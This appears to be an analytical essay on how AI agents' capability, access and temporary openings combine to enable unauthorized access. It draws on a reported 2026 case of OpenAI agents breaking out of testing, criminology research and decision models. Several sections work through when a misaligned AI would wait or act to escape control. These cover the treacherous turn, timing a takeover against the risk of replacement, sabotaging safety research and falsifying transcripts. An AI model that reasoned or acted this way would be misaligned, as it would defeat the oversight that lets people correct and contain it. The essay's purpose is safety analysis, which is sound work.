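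*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that Bonta said he rejected the idea of passing the blame to machines. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer. The court has not yet decided whether the state is right.

The lawsuit concerns who was responsible for the agents' access, not what caused it. The state's argument depends partly on the models' skill. The state describes them as able to find new flaws and carry out attacks by themselves, and the same test environment would have been much less dangerous with weaker models. A developer can be to blame for failing to contain a model even if containment matters so much because the model is capable. A ruling against OpenAI would therefore be compatible with the view that capability brings access.

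The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI could hardly call the July attack an outlier if most of those cases resembled it, but the number would mean much less if most involved a single agent opening a forbidden web page. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

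### Facts that would help to decide

Three kinds of information would help to separate the readings, and the public has only part of each:

- The number of agents of each model that OpenAI launched. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI launched equal numbers of each, an agent on the research model was about 19 times as likely to take part. If it launched 19 times as many on the research model, there was no difference. OpenAI removed some of the figures about these experiments from METR's report.
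- What happened in the other 80 or so cases. A list of the model, its access and the outcome in each case would show whether more capable models got further with the same access.
- What the same models would do under tighter controls. OpenAI has run some of its safeguards on records of the attack, but its agreement with METR excluded the question of how effective the safeguards were.

Even the launch figures would leave some doubt about the role of skill. OpenAI says the two models are comparable in scale but that it trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents, so a higher rate of participation could come from a difference in propensity.

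The records may also contain errors. METR found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of the transcripts it examined, though only in small and obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see.

Rerunning the model would be the most direct check. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run models involved in an incident in similar situations, and ideally to learn how their behaviour changes when developers remove parts of the training data. METR could not do this here because OpenAI had deactivated the research model and locked it away.

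### Changing one factor at a time

After the attack, OpenAI measured how often models compromise systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, replacing OpenAI's lighter research prompts with the software and system prompt from its products could reduce the rate to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI describes this as a change in propensity. The drop is evidence that the same model can behave very differently in another setup, but it doesn't measure the model's ability to compromise such systems.

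The effect of a hundredfold reduction in the breakout rate on safety also depends on the original rate. Suppose OpenAI launches 20,000 independent agents. If each one's chance of breaking out falls from 1% to 0.01%, the chance that at least one succeeds falls only from almost 100% to 86%. If each one's chance falls from 0.01% to 0.0001%, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 86% to 2%. One success can be enough, because agents can share what they find, as they did in July.

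OpenAI also compared agents with different amounts of runtime compute and found that those that reasoned for longer were more likely to take part in the message board. The AI Security Institute similarly found that a larger token budget can reveal abilities that don't appear with a smaller one, but in OpenAI's comparison the extra tokens also led to extra access. An operator who raises an agent's token limit may therefore also loosen its other limits.

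Even a comparison that keeps the model fixed can miss how earlier access affected that model. OpenAI trained the research model during a period when agents had an unintended message board and internet access. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common over part of that training, in which some successful cheating earned rewards. The model got out in July partly because of what it had learned from access it should not have had in May.

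Yang and colleagues varied an assistant's powers and its objective separately, but they worked in a grid world with boxes and walls. A comparable experiment on obtaining access would need realistic computer systems and models that differ in skill.

### An experiment with several models and levels of access

In the simulated company proposed earlier to test whether skill brings access, every model starts with the same access. To measure how skill and access interact, researchers could add a protected server and test four models of increasing skill at each of three levels of access: an isolated computer, the same computer with a shared software service, and an ordinary employee's account. None of these levels would include permission to use the server, and researchers would measure the share of runs in which an agent gets into it.

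Invented results for the weakest and strongest models, at the narrowest and widest levels of access, show what each reading predicts:

| Reading | Weak model, narrow access | Weak model, wide access | Strong model, narrow access | Strong model, wide access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability matters most | 1% | 2% | 40% | 45% |
| Access matters most | 1% | 40% | 2% | 45% |
| Both must coincide | 1% | 2% | 2% | 45% |

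The strong model with wide access succeeds equally often in all three cases, so its success rate alone doesn't show which reading is correct. The July attack doesn't show this either, because it involved highly capable models that could all reach the shared service.

As in the comparison of models with different tools, the useful measure is how much the strong model's lead changes with access. If both must coincide, the change is

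(45 − 2) − (2 − 1) = 42 percentage points.

In the other two cases it is 4 points, which 200 runs for each combination could not distinguish from zero.

Evaluators should test every combination under two conditions. In the first, they would tell the agent to get into the server, which measures whether it can. In the second, they would give it ordinary office tasks, some of them impossible, and see whether it tries to get in. If a strong model got in 45% of the time when told to and 1% of the time otherwise, most of the protection would come from its low propensity to try, and a few impossible tasks might be enough to remove that protection.

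Tests of single agents would probably understate the danger. If none of 200 agents gained unauthorized access, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 300 successes among 20,000 agents. Researchers should also test groups of a hundred or more agents that share a service, and count a group as successful if any member gains access. Comparing groups whose members can leave each other messages with groups whose members can't would show how much the message board contributed to the July agents' reach.

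## Lasting access and temporary openings

In an experiment like that one, an agent's surroundings stay the same in every run, whereas a real company changes from day to day. The payment agent has its email account and list of approved suppliers every day, but the manager is away only some weeks. Other AI systems have lasting access to a budget or millions of users. Their temporary openings might include an unrepaired software fault or a political crisis that leaves officials too busy to watch anything else.

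An inventory of permissions lists the settings an administrator chose, so it includes lasting access but not temporary openings such as a fault or the manager's holiday. It would show the same accounts, limits and suppliers during her week away as in an ordinary week. Yet the company could recover a wrong payment of $40,000 in an ordinary week and would probably lose it while she was away.

How long access has to last depends on what the agent would do with it. A minute is enough to send a payment, but a week is too short to build a factory. A fault that nobody repairs for five years provides lasting access for most purposes, even if nobody intended to grant it.

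An agent can also use a temporary opening to get lasting access. During the manager's week away, it could add a supplier to the approved list or create a second login, and either would still be there when she came back. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) addresses a similar problem with coding agents, whose code may reach a product before they can be shut down. The paper therefore requires a review before any code is added. If staff find a problem afterwards, they trace everything the agent has contributed since the last clean baseline, remove it from every build and check it again. For the company, this would mean checking all the agent's changes since the manager's last evening review, as well as the week's payments.

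### How rare openings add up

If an opening has a chance p of occurring in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one in n periods is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001 a day, this is about 31% over a year.

| Chance per day | At least one in 30 days | In a year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.3% | 3.6% | 31% |
| 0.001 | 3% | 31% | 97% |
| 0.01 | 26% | 97% | Almost 100% |

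So the time an agent spends running matters as well as its permissions. If the company runs its agent for one day a year, the chance that it encounters an opening that year is 0.1%. Running the agent every day with the same permissions raises the chance to 31%.

An opening does no harm unless the agent notices and takes it. If the agent takes one in ten, the daily chance that it takes an opening falls to 0.0001, and the chance over a year to 3.6%. Real openings also tend to last for several days. If the agent has an opening on one day in a thousand on average, but each opening lasts ten days, the chance of having any opening in a year is only about 4%, though the agent then has much longer to use it.

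### Copies of one model

The same formula works for copies only if their openings are independent. With 1,000 independent copies on a single day, it gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. But if all the copies work under the same manager, they all have the opening when she is away and none has it otherwise, so the chance is still 0.1%.

The figure of 63% would be right for copies at 1,000 companies whose managers take their holidays independently. Even then, the copies share their weights, so they probably respond to an opening in much the same way. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is the kind whose copies would all take such an opening. With 10,000 companies, about ten have an opening on any given day. If each copy instead had an independent 10% chance of taking an opening, the chance of at least one incident that day would be 63%. Because the copies all act alike, the chance is about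 10%, but if there is one incident, there will probably be around ten.

The expected number of incidents is one in both cases. Shared weights make an incident less likely on any particular day but more serious, because it happens in many places at once. Because the weights are shared, every company also learns something about its own copy when another is caught. Real copies fall between the two cases because their instructions differ and their output is partly random.

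### An opening as a state that soon changes

A Markov decision process can represent the manager's holiday by splitting the agent's desk into two states, one with the manager present and one with her away. In both states, the agent can move to the ledger or the inbox and stay there, and when she is away it can also do this with the payments page. With uniformly distributed rewards, the desk's POWER is 3/4 while she is away and 2/3 once she is back, assuming she never goes away again.

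If she does go away again, the agent may be able to wait. Suppose a new opening comes with chance p each day. Getting into the payments page at the next opening is then worth a fraction

γp / (1 − γ(1 − p))

of what getting in today would be worth. With p = 0.001, the fraction is 9% for an agent with a daily discount factor of 0.99, 50% for one with 0.999 and 91% for one with 0.9999. A missed opening therefore costs a patient agent little and an impatient one nearly everything.

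The bound that Turner and colleagues proved doesn't apply here, because it covers states an agent can move between at will, and this agent can't control when its manager is on holiday.

The opening matters much less if the payments page logs the agent out when the manager returns. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.999, one day's reward is only about 0.1% of the total. But an irreversible transfer has a lasting effect even if the agent had access for only a minute, because the money is missing in every later state.

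### Acting now or waiting

An AI system that wanted to do something people would stop would have to decide when to try. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success today and expects a 60% chance in a year, when it will have more skill and access. If r is the chance that its developer replaces or corrects it before then, its chance of success if it waits is

(1 − r) × 60%.

Waiting is better as long as r is below 5/6, or about 83%. The table shows how this depends on the monthly risk.

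| Chance of replacement or correction each month | Chance of lasting a year | Chance of success if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 32% |
| 10% | 28% | 17% |
| 15% | 14% | 9% |
| 20% | 7% | 4% |

If the system has nothing to lose by trying, it should wait when the monthly risk is 5% or 10% and act now when the risk is 15% or 20%. The inequality in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* implies that a system that dislikes failure, or gets much of what it wants from ordinary work, might not try at all.

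Waiting makes sense here only because the chance of success improves. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) leaves out this improvement by assuming that a confrontation always succeeds. In its model, an agent collects a steady reward, faces some risk that humans will shut it down, and can end that risk by confronting them at a cost C. If the risk stays constant, the agent has no reason to wait. It should confront humans at once if the gain exceeds C, and otherwise never.

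Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a system for which acting now and waiting both look bad. In its story, set in 2028, a misaligned model called CoCo-Q finds several security vulnerabilities in its data centre. None offers a plan good enough to justify the risk of getting caught, so it never attempts a takeover. It also can't expect a better chance later, because a more capable model will soon replace it. It subtly sabotages safety research instead, and its successor eventually takes over.

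Replacement matters less to a system whose successor would pursue the same goals. If the chance of replacement, r, is 85% in the example, waiting gives a 9% chance of success, so acting now is the better choice. But if there is also a 20% chance that the successor shares the system's goals, and such a successor would have a 60% chance of success, waiting becomes the better choice. The successor adds 0.85 × 0.2 × 60%, or about 10 percentage points, which brings the chance of success from waiting to about 19%.

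Redwood Research thinks an early system can't count on its successors sharing its goals. Two misaligned models may well have different goals, and developers could make that more likely by changing the training data between generations. A model trying to shape its successor's goals would have to do so in secret, and its own developers had already failed to give it the goals they intended.

A developer could therefore offer to donate to a foundation that represents the model's interests if the model reveals its misalignment and reports the vulnerabilities it knows about. The main difficulty is convincing the model that people will pay. In Carlsmith's terms, a credible offer raises the value of the best plan that doesn't involve a takeover.

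### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's treacherous turn is a case where waiting is the better choice. A system that expects its chances of success to improve, and thinks its developers are unlikely to change it first, has good reason to behave well until it is strong enough to act against them.

Bostrom adds that a system can make such a turn without having planned it. He imagines a system whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, the only way to do this is to give helpful answers and make money, so it does both sincerely. Once it is capable enough, it realises that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. A search for hidden plans during the early period would fail because the system had not yet formed any.

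Even a system that is about to be replaced might act to help its successor. Bostrom describes one that expects its programmers to give the next system a similar goal. It deliberately malfunctions in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure think they have learned something important and trust the next system more.

The turn also differs from using a temporary opening. A system that has become strong enough can act on almost any day, while a weaker one needs an opening, such as the week when the manager is away. Openings therefore matter most for systems of moderate capability, which can succeed only when circumstances help.

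When developers replace or retrain their models often, a model has less to gain by waiting. This may lead to earlier and weaker attempts, which people would be more likely to stop and could learn from. Frequent replacement or retraining would be a bad choice if the early attempts could already do great damage.

Whether people get such warnings depends partly on how patience varies between models. If the tendency to pursue hidden goals grows gradually from one generation to the next, an impatient model should reveal its hidden goals before a patient one succeeds. But developers train against misbehaviour they can see. If that training mostly removes the impatient models, the rest will be either harmless or patient, and ordinary safety tests may not tell the two apart.

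### What criminology adds

Nobody has good data on how AI systems respond to openings, but criminologists have studied the question in people for decades. In 1979, Cohen and Felson proposed routine activity theory, which says that a theft or an assault happens only when someone willing to commit it meets a suitable target with no capable guardian present. The guardian is usually a neighbour, a colleague or a passer-by, not a police officer. The theory helped explain why crime in the United States rose in the 1960s even though people were becoming richer and better educated. More women worked outside the home, so more houses stood empty during the day, and televisions had become light enough to carry away.

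Darkness is a convenient opening to study because governments shift its timing when they move the clocks. Doleac and Sanders (2015), in *Under the Cover of Darkness*, compared robberies just before and just after the change to daylight saving time in the United States. They also used the four-week extension of daylight saving in 2007 to help separate the effect of light from that of the season. Daily robberies fell by 7%. According to Brookings' *Fighting crime with Daylight Saving Time*, robberies fell by 27% in the evening hour that gained light.

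*Crime Time*, a study of police records in Chile, found that an extra hour of evening light reduced crime by 20% and that losing an hour increased it by as much. Moving the clocks is unlikely to change how many people want to rob someone, so this is strong evidence that opportunity matters separately from motive.

Reducing opportunities for crime usually does more than move it elsewhere, contrary to a common objection. In the American study, the mornings became darker but had no more robberies than before. The total for the day also fell, which would not have happened if offenders had simply moved to other hours. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that reduced opportunities for crime. They found that displacement was the exception and, when it occurred, was usually smaller than the gain.

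From October 1998, the European Union required every new car to have an electronic immobiliser, which prevents hot-wiring. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, found that Dutch thieves shifted substantially to older cars, but found no sign that they turned to motorcycles. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), estimates that the device reduced car theft by 40%, even after allowing for thefts that moved to unprotected cars. After about ten years, thieves learned to start protected cars by reprogramming their electronics.

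The best evidence for the objection comes from Bogotá. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. Crime fell modestly on the treated streets, but in most cases it appeared to move to neighbouring ones. In an earlier version (2019), they wrote that they could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2 to 3%. Property crime moved most easily, while homicide and rape may have fallen by about 5% across the city. One interpretation they offer is that crimes with a sustained motive move, while crimes of passion may not happen if the moment passes.

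An AI agent that keeps trying to finish a task is more like a thief with a sustained motive. It can look for another opening at any hour, and it may find a new method in hours, whereas car thieves needed ten years. The OpenAI agents of July 2026, for example, built a new message board within days of losing the old one. The research on crime therefore gives good reason to treat opportunity as a separate factor, but less reason to expect that closing one opening will stop a persistent agent.

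### What deployment records could show

Incident reports are a poor guide to how often openings occur, because they include only the openings that somebody used and somebody else noticed. The company would also need to record, on ordinary days, whether anyone reviewed the payments, how many hours passed before the review, and whether the monitoring software was running. For each software fault, it would need the dates when the fault appeared and was repaired. Much of this information already exists in staff calendars and version histories.

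Evaluators could then use the agent's logs to check how often it noticed an opening and what it did. Unused openings would give almost no evidence about the agent's propensities if it never noticed them. If it noticed fifty and used none, that would be some evidence, though a patient agent might be waiting for a better opening.

The company would need a long record to show that openings are rare. If it examined a full year and found none, the daily chance of an opening could still be as high as about 0.8%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an opening in the following year would be about 95% likely. To show that the daily chance was below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 days without an opening, or a little over eight years.

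Nine similar companies could collect that much evidence in one year by pooling their records. They would have to agree on what to count, such as any hour in which an agent could send more than $5,000 and nobody could reverse the payment in time.
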